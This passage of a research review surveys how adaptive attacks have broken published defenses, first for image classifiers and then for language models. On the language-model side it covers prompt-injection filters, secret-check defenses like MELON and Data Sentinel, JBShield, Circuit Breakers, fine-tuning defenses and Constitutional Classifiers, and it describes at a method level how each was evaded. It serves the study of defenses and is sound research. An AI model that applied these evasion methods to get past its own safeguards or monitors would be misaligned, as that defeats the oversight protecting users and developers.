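Building attacks by hand takes time, so Croce and Hein measured how well a fixed test, AutoAttack, could find weaknesses without being adapted to each defense. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 defenses published at recent machine-learning and computer-vision conferences.

Accuracy was lower than reported in all but one case. Most published figures were off by a modest amount, but among 49 cases, the drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 and 30 points in 8.

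AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues examined four of the same defenses, and in two cases they broke the defense completely while AutoAttack only partly succeeded. One was k-winners-take-all, proposed by Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image make the network's output jump, so the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to the wider trend. AutoAttack reduced the defense's accuracy to 18.5%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image at each step.

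They conclude that no automatic tool can test every defense, because someone can always build a weak defense that stops any particular attack. They also warn against using their own attacks as templates.

### The "ensemble everything everywhere" defense

A 2024 defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere" looked unusually convincing. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of a network and combines them with a voting rule called CrossMax. CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or label dominates, then uses the third-highest score for each label. "Ensemble everything everywhere" reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

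The defenders had tested their model with AutoAttack and had a second argument that it was robust. When they started from a blank image and searched for one the model would classify as a cat, with no limit on how much the image could change, the result looked like a cat. They argued that earlier robust models had behaved the same way and that the search had clearly been able to follow the gradient.

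In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the original attack by altering the model's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the images, so its failures against the real defense were weak evidence that the defense was robust.

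They then built a stronger attack in stages. Mainly, they replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that easier model and used the resulting images against the real one. Each row below the PGD row adds something to the attack above it. The figures come from 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
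| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over randomness (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a C&W-style loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Every technique in the table predates the defense. Zhang and colleagues argue that breaking a defense now rarely requires new ideas, only a thorough use of known ones. They also note that realistic-looking changes are weak evidence of robustness, since this model produced some despite having very little robustness. Their results apply to the models they could train with the released code. The defense's inventors had reported higher figures for larger models and for versions with adversarial training, which they had not released.

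The first version of the re-evaluation also had an error. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's budget from the previous attack's result instead of from the original image, so the changes to the images were up to ten times larger than the defense allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's inventors, found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original images and defense.

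### Cases from 2025 and 2026

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) still described a "persistent cycle" in which adaptive attacks break newly proposed defenses. In recent papers, researchers show more awareness of gradient masking, though they don't always rule it out.

Gradient masking can also occur in undefended models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers that read marks on voting ballots. Ordinary training had made some of them so confident that their gradients became exactly zero, much as in defensive distillation. Modifying AutoAttack's DLR loss overcame the problem.

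*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One compression model, Hyperprior, masked gradients and failed under adaptive attack. Two others, designed to produce realistic images, lost only a little accuracy. Attacks with true gradients were the best or nearly the best against the more closely studied of these two, as expected if its gradients are useful. But at a larger budget of 16/255, an attack with approximate gradients sometimes did better, which suggests some masking.

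The same testing mistake has appeared in privacy research. In a model inversion attack, someone uses a trained model to reconstruct images from its training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers developed defenses that change the gradients these attacks rely on, then tested them with fixed attacks and settings. In such a test, a reconstruction may fail because one search got stuck, even though the private information is still in the model.

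*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defense that misleads attackers who estimate gradients from a model's output scores. The paper tests it against EOT and PendulumAttack, a method that looks for patterns in a defense's behavior, and judges it by whichever attack worked better. The defense still protected the model. The paper argues that averaging removes random noise but not a consistent shift in direction.

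That argument explains why EOT fails, but it doesn't rule out other attacks. EOT also failed against *The Odds are Odd* until someone changed the objective. Both attacks in the new test came from earlier work. An attacker who knew how this defense shifts the gradient could try to estimate the shift and correct for it.

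## How language-model defenses were broken by adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly every new image defense came with an adaptive test. Five years later, most language-model defenses still did not. Their developers tested them with known jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran an attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than the state of image research a decade earlier. In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, they attacked twelve defenses and broke all of them. The original evaluations of most of these defenses had found attack success rates near zero, but most of the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

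### Four ways to search for an attack

Every attack followed the same loop: propose some inputs, score the results, keep the most promising inputs and use them to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient descent: they ran GCG against one defense only, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning: a language model wrote the attacks, and training made it more likely to write the kind that scored well. It received the methods section of the defense's own paper and worked on each goal in 32 sessions of five attempts.
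- Evolutionary search: Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, and another model graded the results from 1 to 10. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.
- People: more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges.

For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best and generally kept the benchmark that the defense's inventors had used. They warn that the resulting rates are not necessarily comparable and are not a ranking of the defenses. They left out designs that commit an assistant to a plan before it reads any outside text, because injections could not succeed against those designs in most of the chosen scenarios.

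### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest defenses change the text around an untrusted document. Spotlighting marks part of the text with special delimiters to show the model what to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the document. Both are meant to stop injections that distract the model from the user's task. Many successful injections instead presented the attacker's task as a necessary part of the user's, so a reminder of the user's task did not stop them.

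Static attacks had rarely beaten either defense in some tests, but their success rate depended heavily on the model. Against Spotlighting, they succeeded 1% of the time on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, but 28% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

RPO, a defense against jailbreaks, uses gradients to find a protective prompt that blocks a collection of known attacks. Reinforcement learning attacks got past it 98% of the time and GCG attacks 96%. The same types of attack worked with and without protective prompts.

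In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already found similar weaknesses in eight defenses, three of which only changed the prompt. They tested assistants built on two small models, Vicuna and Llama 3, in 100 cases. Their attacker had white-box access and used versions of GCG to try to make the assistant call a tool the attacker chose.

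Every adaptive attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. Without a defense, the original injections had succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama 3. Those injections contained no optimized text, so part of the increase came from the stronger attack and would have appeared on an undefended model too. Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations of defenses.

### Training on known attacks

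The paper introducing MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist attacks, reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools such as email and reads text planted by an attacker. The evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, compared with 100% against ordinary Llama 3.3. The training raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

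StruQ also trains a model to separate instructions from data. An attack using reinforcement learning succeeded against it in every case tested, mostly with text that imitated instructions from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure to StruQ's reliance on attacks computed in advance, an approach that had also failed to protect image classifiers.

Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when that activity is leading toward harmful content. In one experiment in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), the researchers supplied the opening words of a harmful reply, and the trained model's activity diverged sharply from the original model's while it was still processing those words. In principle, such a defense doesn't have to recognize any particular jailbreak, because every jailbreak has to end in harmful content.

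*Breaking Circuit Breakers* points out that the original evaluation of circuit breakers used only attacks that tried to make the model begin its response with a chosen opening. It reports that the defense was moderately vulnerable when the opening changed. The defense also raised refusals of harmless prompts on one benchmark from 4% to 38.5%.

Schwinn and Geisler attacked the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Derya and Sunar (2026) recount in *Revisiting JBShield* that the original evaluation had included an attack of this kind, but that with three modifications the attack succeeded every time on both released models. Only someone who holds a model's weights can change its embeddings, so this result matters mainly for open-weight models. Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench with ordinary text, so the defense wasn't especially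 strong against text attacks either.

### Filters

A filter is a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs. Nasr and colleagues tested three small classifiers (Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard) and Model Armor, a commercial product from Google. Their attack search received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which many real attackers would not see.

The table shows results on AgentDojo for these filters, the two prompt defenses, and MELON, which relies on a secret check. All columns except the last are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack rates come from a subset of 80 test cases, while the share of user tasks completed comes from the whole benchmark.

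| Defense | User tasks completed | Static attack | Search attack | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

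PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the assistant completed only about half as many user tasks with it. PromptGuard interfered little with ordinary work but stopped few attacks. Many successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block much legitimate text.

A static test can reveal little about a defense, as the results on GPT-5 Mini show. The benchmark's static attack never worked on this model, even without a defense, so any defense would have had a perfect score. The search succeeded 75% of the time on the same undefended model. GPT-5 Mini still resisted more than the other models did, and Spotlighting seemed to help it. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would overcome this resistance, but they did not test this.

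Zhan and colleagues included the detector's output in the attack's objective, as Carlini and Wagner had done with image detectors. One fine-tuned detector caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted injections on Vicuna and 10% on Llama 3. A perplexity filter caught 65% of ordinary GCG strings, but only about 1% of strings from a search that kept the text readable.

### JBShield and its proposed repair

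JBShield examines a model's internal activity instead of the text. It scores each prompt for harmful content and for signs of a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. The JBShield paper reports that an adaptive version of GCG never succeeded against the defense on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but it does not describe that attack's objective in detail.

Derya and Sunar built their own attack in stages. They first changed GCG's objective to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, but JBShield still caught nearly every attempt, and the success rate never exceeded 6.1%. They then targeted only the detector. Lowering the harmful-content score succeeded 50% of the time, but many prompts that escaped detection no longer produced a harmful answer. Pursuing both goals together raised the success rate to 53.4%.

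The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold on every prompt from the combined attack, but JBShield flags a prompt only when it detects both signals, and the attack had suppressed the other one. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind left the attack's success rate between 43.6% and 64.1%. A second component of JBShield, which steers the model's activity back toward refusal, lowered the rate from 53.4% to 30.7%.

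Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how far the model's activity points in a "refusal direction", the average difference between its activity on harmful and on harmless requests. RTV takes this measurement for the last five tokens at each of three layers, which gives 15 numbers. It flags a prompt if these numbers resemble neither those of ordinary harmless requests nor those of ordinary harmful ones.

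With a threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attacks on JBShield. The best new attack, designed with full knowledge of RTV, succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many search steps on average. Derya and Sunar attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's aims, since weakening refusal changes the same measurements that must stay normal to evade RTV.

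RTV performs less well against readable jailbreaks. It caught 58% of PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, while JBShield, which had seen examples of each attack, caught 77% and 97%. All the tests used one model. The adaptive attacks on RTV tried only to make prompts resemble harmless requests, but RTV also lets through prompts that resemble ordinary harmful ones, presumably because the model should refuse those by itself. The 7% figure is a first result from RTV's own inventors, and an outside team might well raise it.

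### Secret checks

Two of the twelve defenses depend on a hidden test. One of them, Data Sentinel, instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the document that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has presumably followed instructions in the document instead. The Data Sentinel paper reported that the defense missed almost no attacks, including some adaptive ones.

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find inputs that passed the detector's check but made the target model do the attacker's task instead of the user's. The model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as without the defense. The successful inputs redefined the user's task rather than telling the model to abandon it, so the detector did not flag them.

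MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarize. If the assistant takes the same actions both times, the document must have caused them. An attacker can defeat this by making the assistant act differently in the two runs. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how MELON works, because some injections happened to take effect only in the real run. With full knowledge of the method, it succeeded 95% of the time.

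### People against automated search

The human contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of them, while the search succeeded on 69%.

This comparison is between hundreds of people and a single run of a search program, and Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would help the search considerably. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. The result supports using both methods, but it doesn't show that a typical expert beats the program.

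Most human submissions failed. Against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% succeeded, compared with 11.1% without the defense. Contestants still produced 69 successful injections against MELON in total, so a low success rate per submission can make a defense look stronger than it is. The rate can also make a defense look weaker. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to have made the model that much weaker, and the rate depends on who took part and how often they resubmitted an attack that worked.

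### When the judge is wrong

An automated attacker optimizes whatever score it receives, even when that score is wrong. In the StruQ tests, the reinforcement-learning attacker got a high score by repeating a phrase many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the high score was not evidence about the defense. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. In the human contest, judges also had to settle appeals where AgentDojo's automatic scoring had failed.

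Prompt injections are easier to score, but the results can still be misleading. Zhan and colleagues' main measure counted garbled output as a failed attack, so a defense could score better by making the assistant produce more of it. This is partly why repeating the user's request after the untrusted text looked like a strong defense on Vicuna.

The choice of denominator can also change a result. The 53.4% success rate against JBShield is a share of the 88 requests for which the search produced a candidate attack. Across all 100 requests the rate is 47%, which still refutes a claim of 0%. No plausible scoring error could explain MetaSecAlign's rise from 2% to 96%. Scoring errors matter more for small rates. RTV's 7% is about seven replies, so a few wrong verdicts would change it noticeably.

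### Defenses against malicious fine-tuning

Anyone who has a model's weights can keep training it on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Some defenses try to counter this by anchoring the model's safe behavior or by making harmful training ruin its general abilities. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveyed fifteen of them. All were designed for a limited attacker, for example one who trains only briefly or changes the weights only slightly, but nothing enforces such limits once the weights are public.

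They tested six of the fifteen on four open-weight models by running an ordinary attack for longer. They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. A judge model rated the replies from 0 (useless for the harmful request) to 1.

All 72 models ended up more harmful than they started. The smallest increase was only 0.022, but the average was 0.372. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

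One defense, VAA, kept the harmfulness of the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model was weaker from the start, with 42.5% accuracy on general tests compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. On another model, Qwen3, VAA failed to keep harmfulness low, but the attack also cut the model's accuracy from 45.5% to 25.5%.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting once, with one dataset, and did not tailor the attack to any defense, so an adaptive attacker might do better. The researchers also can't tell whether VAA would protect Zephyr through a longer attack.

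Another audit, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026), questions these defenses' assumption that a model learns harmful behavior during fine-tuning. Pretrained models already contain a good deal of harmful knowledge, so an attacker may be able to extract it with a jailbreak, without any fine-tuning.

Inventors of newer defenses have started to run adaptive tests themselves. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests a defense called PATCHER with four categories of adaptive attack, including changes to the attacker's training settings and loss function. This is better than testing with a single fixed attack, but JBShield had also passed an adaptive test run by its own inventors.

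### What a single attempt misses

A real attacker can try something, read the reply and try again. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much this matters in 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or refusing a forged instruction. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds but the defender did not, as if the attacker had opened a new chat each time.

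| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues, for ICML 2026, gave the 15-round figures as 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising when the contests stopped at round 15, so an attacker with more rounds would probably have done better.

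Extra attempts help even if the attacker learns nothing from them. To measure the effect of learning separately, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios and gave every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history won none.

Memory helps the defender too. In another experiment on three scenarios, attackers won 57.4% of contests against a defender that started afresh each time and 31.5% against one that remembered the conversation. A service that lets users open new chats at will loses this advantage unless it tracks those users in some other way.

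The averages also hide large differences between scenarios. In a repeat with 60 contests per model, attackers extracted a protected password from Opus 30 times, from GPT-5.4 six times and from Gemini three times. When the attack relied on a forged authority, Gemini failed 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never. Telling the defender in its prompt to trust the main task over later additions that contradicted it stopped all forged-authority attacks in one experiment but had no effect on the password scenario. Most of the other comparisons use only five contests per pair of models in each scenario. The automatic checks also sometimes missed a secret that the defender revealed while refusing.

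Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful attacks and replayed them unchanged. The attacks worked 67.2% of the time on the model they had beaten, but only 11.8% of the time on the other two. This is one reason replayed prompts understate what an adaptive attacker can do.

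## How many defenses fail, and which ones have held

Researchers broke nearly every defense they re-examined, but they did not choose those defenses at random. The table lists the main audits and how each team chose its targets. "Broken" includes partial breaks.

| Audit | Year | Tested | Broken | How the team chose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 2017 | 10 | 10 | All the detectors in the first seven papers on the approach |
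| Athalye and colleagues | 2018 | 9 | 7 | Every white-box defense without a proof at one conference |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 2020 | 13 | 13 | To illustrate different ideas |
| Croce and Hein | 2020 | 49 results | 13 fell by more than 10 points | Recent conference papers |
| Zhan and colleagues | 2025 | 8 | 8 | Several types of defense against prompt injection |
| Nasr and colleagues | 2025 | 12 | 12 | Several types, leaving out designs their injections could rarely beat |
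| Zloczower and colleagues | 2026 | 6 | 6 | From fifteen defenses against harmful fine-tuning |

Croce and Hein used a fixed attack, so their count measures something different. The other six audits add up to 56 broken defenses out of 58, but these were not a representative sample, so the 97% rate can't be applied to all defenses. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs "for illustrative and pedagogical purposes", which favored defenses they could show how to break. Athalye and colleagues left out defenses with mathematical proofs, which were more likely to hold. A team that fails to break a defense also has less to publish. The total also counts one idea twice, because Zhan and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues both attacked the practice of repeating the user's request after an untrusted document.

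Thirteen breaks out of thirteen would leave a lot of uncertainty even if the choice had been random. Suppose a share s of all published defenses is sound. The chance that a random draw of thirteen contains only broken ones is (1 − s)¹³, which equals 5% when

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

At 95% confidence, up to about 21% of defenses could still be sound. The same calculation for the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke gives a limit of 22%. These limits account for random sampling error but not for the auditors' preferences about which defenses to test, so the real uncertainty is larger.

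Athalye and colleagues came closest to an unbiased count because they included every defense of a certain kind from one conference. Seven of the nine failed. If those nine were a random sample, that result would be consistent with as many as 55% of defenses being sound.

Croce and Hein tested more widely and found large overestimates in about a quarter of their 49 results. The true share is probably higher, because an attack adapted to each defense would have found more. *Auto-ART* says overestimates of more than 10 points occurred "in most cases", which does not match Croce and Hein's count.

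The models on RobustBench look much better. Of the 98 defended models in its main CIFAR-10 ranking, only five have a best known robust accuracy below 10%, and all the others keep at least 29%. These models aren't a random sample of defenses either, since most rely on adversarial training, as did the two defenses that survived Athalye and colleagues' audit. The chance that a defense fails therefore seems to depend heavily on its type, so a single failure rate for all defenses would mean little.

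### Adversarial training

Adversarial training chooses a network's weights θ to do as well as possible against the worst allowed change to each image:

minimize over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ]

The average runs over the training images, and S is the set of allowed changes, such as every change of at most 8/255 per pixel value. PGD approximates the inner maximum. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, followed a typical recipe for CIFAR-10:

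1. Take a batch of images and change each one at random within the budget.
2. Run ten PGD steps of 2/255 against the network's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to improve the network's answers, using a loss that balances ordinary and attacked images.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new attacks against the new weights.

On RobustBench, the 2018 network by Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.0%. The best result rose to 59.5% in 2019, 65.9% in 2020 and 71.1% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues set the current record of 73.7% in 2024. An attacker can still fool the best network on more than a quarter of the benchmark's small photographs.

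Stronger or better-adapted attacks have lowered AutoAttack's result by more than two points for only four of the 98 models, although researchers have not examined every model equally closely. Three of the four were built by adding a new component to an already adversarially trained network.

| Added component | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
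|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the record-holding network | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

Each addition seemed to make the original network more robust under AutoAttack, but made it slightly less robust under the best known attack. The robustness came from the adversarial training, and the apparent gains probably came from making the gradients harder to follow.

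### What adversarial training costs

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with networks trained in the usual way. Where Bunzel found a figure for exactly the same architecture, the average loss of accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models do better than that average. They classify 93.65% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. They still make nearly 13 times as many errors, though some of the gap comes from differences in architecture. Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one recovers some accuracy but reduces robustness. One such combination on RobustBench classifies 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 69.7%, four points below the record.

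Training also takes far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The whole run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

More computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on data of varying amount and quality, then fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

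In a small study, people also labeled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed the rest so much that their original labels no longer fit. A budget of 8/255 on such small images sometimes allows a real change of content, so some of the remaining errors on this benchmark are caused by the test itself.

Adversarial training also protects only against the changes in S. The formula doesn't reward a network for resisting larger changes, or different ones such as rotating the image, so a score of 73.7% at 8/255 is little evidence that a network can resist them. RobustBench ranks defenses separately for pixel budgets and for straight-line distance. Training on a weak attack such as FGSM can leave a network vulnerable even to changes within the budget.

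### Constitutional Classifiers

No safeguard for language models has held up in quite the same way. The best ones have made universal jailbreaks slow and difficult to find. The most thoroughly documented of these are the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses alongside its models' safety training.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the first version. Its "constitution" is a plain-language list of content to allow or block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. Training then proceeds as follows:

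1. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, with both harmful and harmless replies.
2. Automatic transformations translate and paraphrase this material and recast some of it in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks.
4. Two classifiers learn from the results, along with a large set of harmless text. One checks what the user sends and the other checks the model's reply.

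After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic tested a prototype defense by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to find one method that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports met the standard, though nine showed success on more than six questions. Many of the best reports exploited the automatic grading, for example by getting the model to produce very long answers that happened to contain the right terms.

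The prototype was too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block requests about chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It also cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The paper's human testing, however, was done on the prototype and not on this version.

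A public challenge followed in February 2025. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline. An automatic grader gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would get, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the challenge.

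### The second generation

Classifiers that checked prompts and replies separately could miss an attack that split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or one that had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. The new classifier needed 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to use it less often.

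Their final system first checks every conversation with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and turns it into a probability of harm. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a mid-sized open-weight model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the exchange classifier, and the system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

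The table compares four designs. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
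| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design had the lowest rate of successful attacks, but that rate is based on only one success in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had 8 successes in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. But the questions and rewards were not the same in every test.

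Participants found four universal jailbreaks for the oldest design, which took 27 hours each on average, and one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none for the other two designs, including the final one, which they attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours. However, experts working outside the reward program did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, with considerable effort and automated tools. When participants in a reward program find no jailbreaks, the reason may therefore be that the program didn't attract the right attackers.

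Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system uses about 1% extra compute and describes its refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation. The baseline for that figure is the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the older design, the drop is about a third.

OpenAI also uses layers, combining refusal training, classifiers and a later search for misuse. On OpenAI's own collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covers only attacks that OpenAI chose, so it doesn't show how long a determined attacker would need to get past the defenses.

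### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has measured how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of work. The testers found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they examined. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information, and it was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

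Some systems had become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. Breaking the first took ten minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's jailbreak team, calls time "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

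| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Same model, other harms and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The 40-fold increase can't represent the whole industry, because it comes from a single pair of systems and the differences between developers and between kinds of harm are large. The times are for experts, and AISI expects novices to need far longer.

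More capable models are not necessarily better protected. In a public competition that AISI helped run, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. AISI attributes most of the improvement to the effort developers put into safeguards. Biological misuse may also be easier to block than other harms because fewer legitimate users ask for similar help.

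AISI's blog listed no second Trends Report by late October 2026, but separate tests give some newer figures. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. This was probably the test of GPT-5.5 covered in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, in which AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied. Six hours is much longer than the ten minutes it took to jailbreak the model in Davies's talk for harms outside biology. OpenAI may have extended its stronger protection to cybersecurity, but the two models could come from different developers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

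Developers still differ widely in how well their models resist attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the cost of breaking four leading models varies more than a hundredfold. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that one of its contributors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

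### What the surviving defenses have in common

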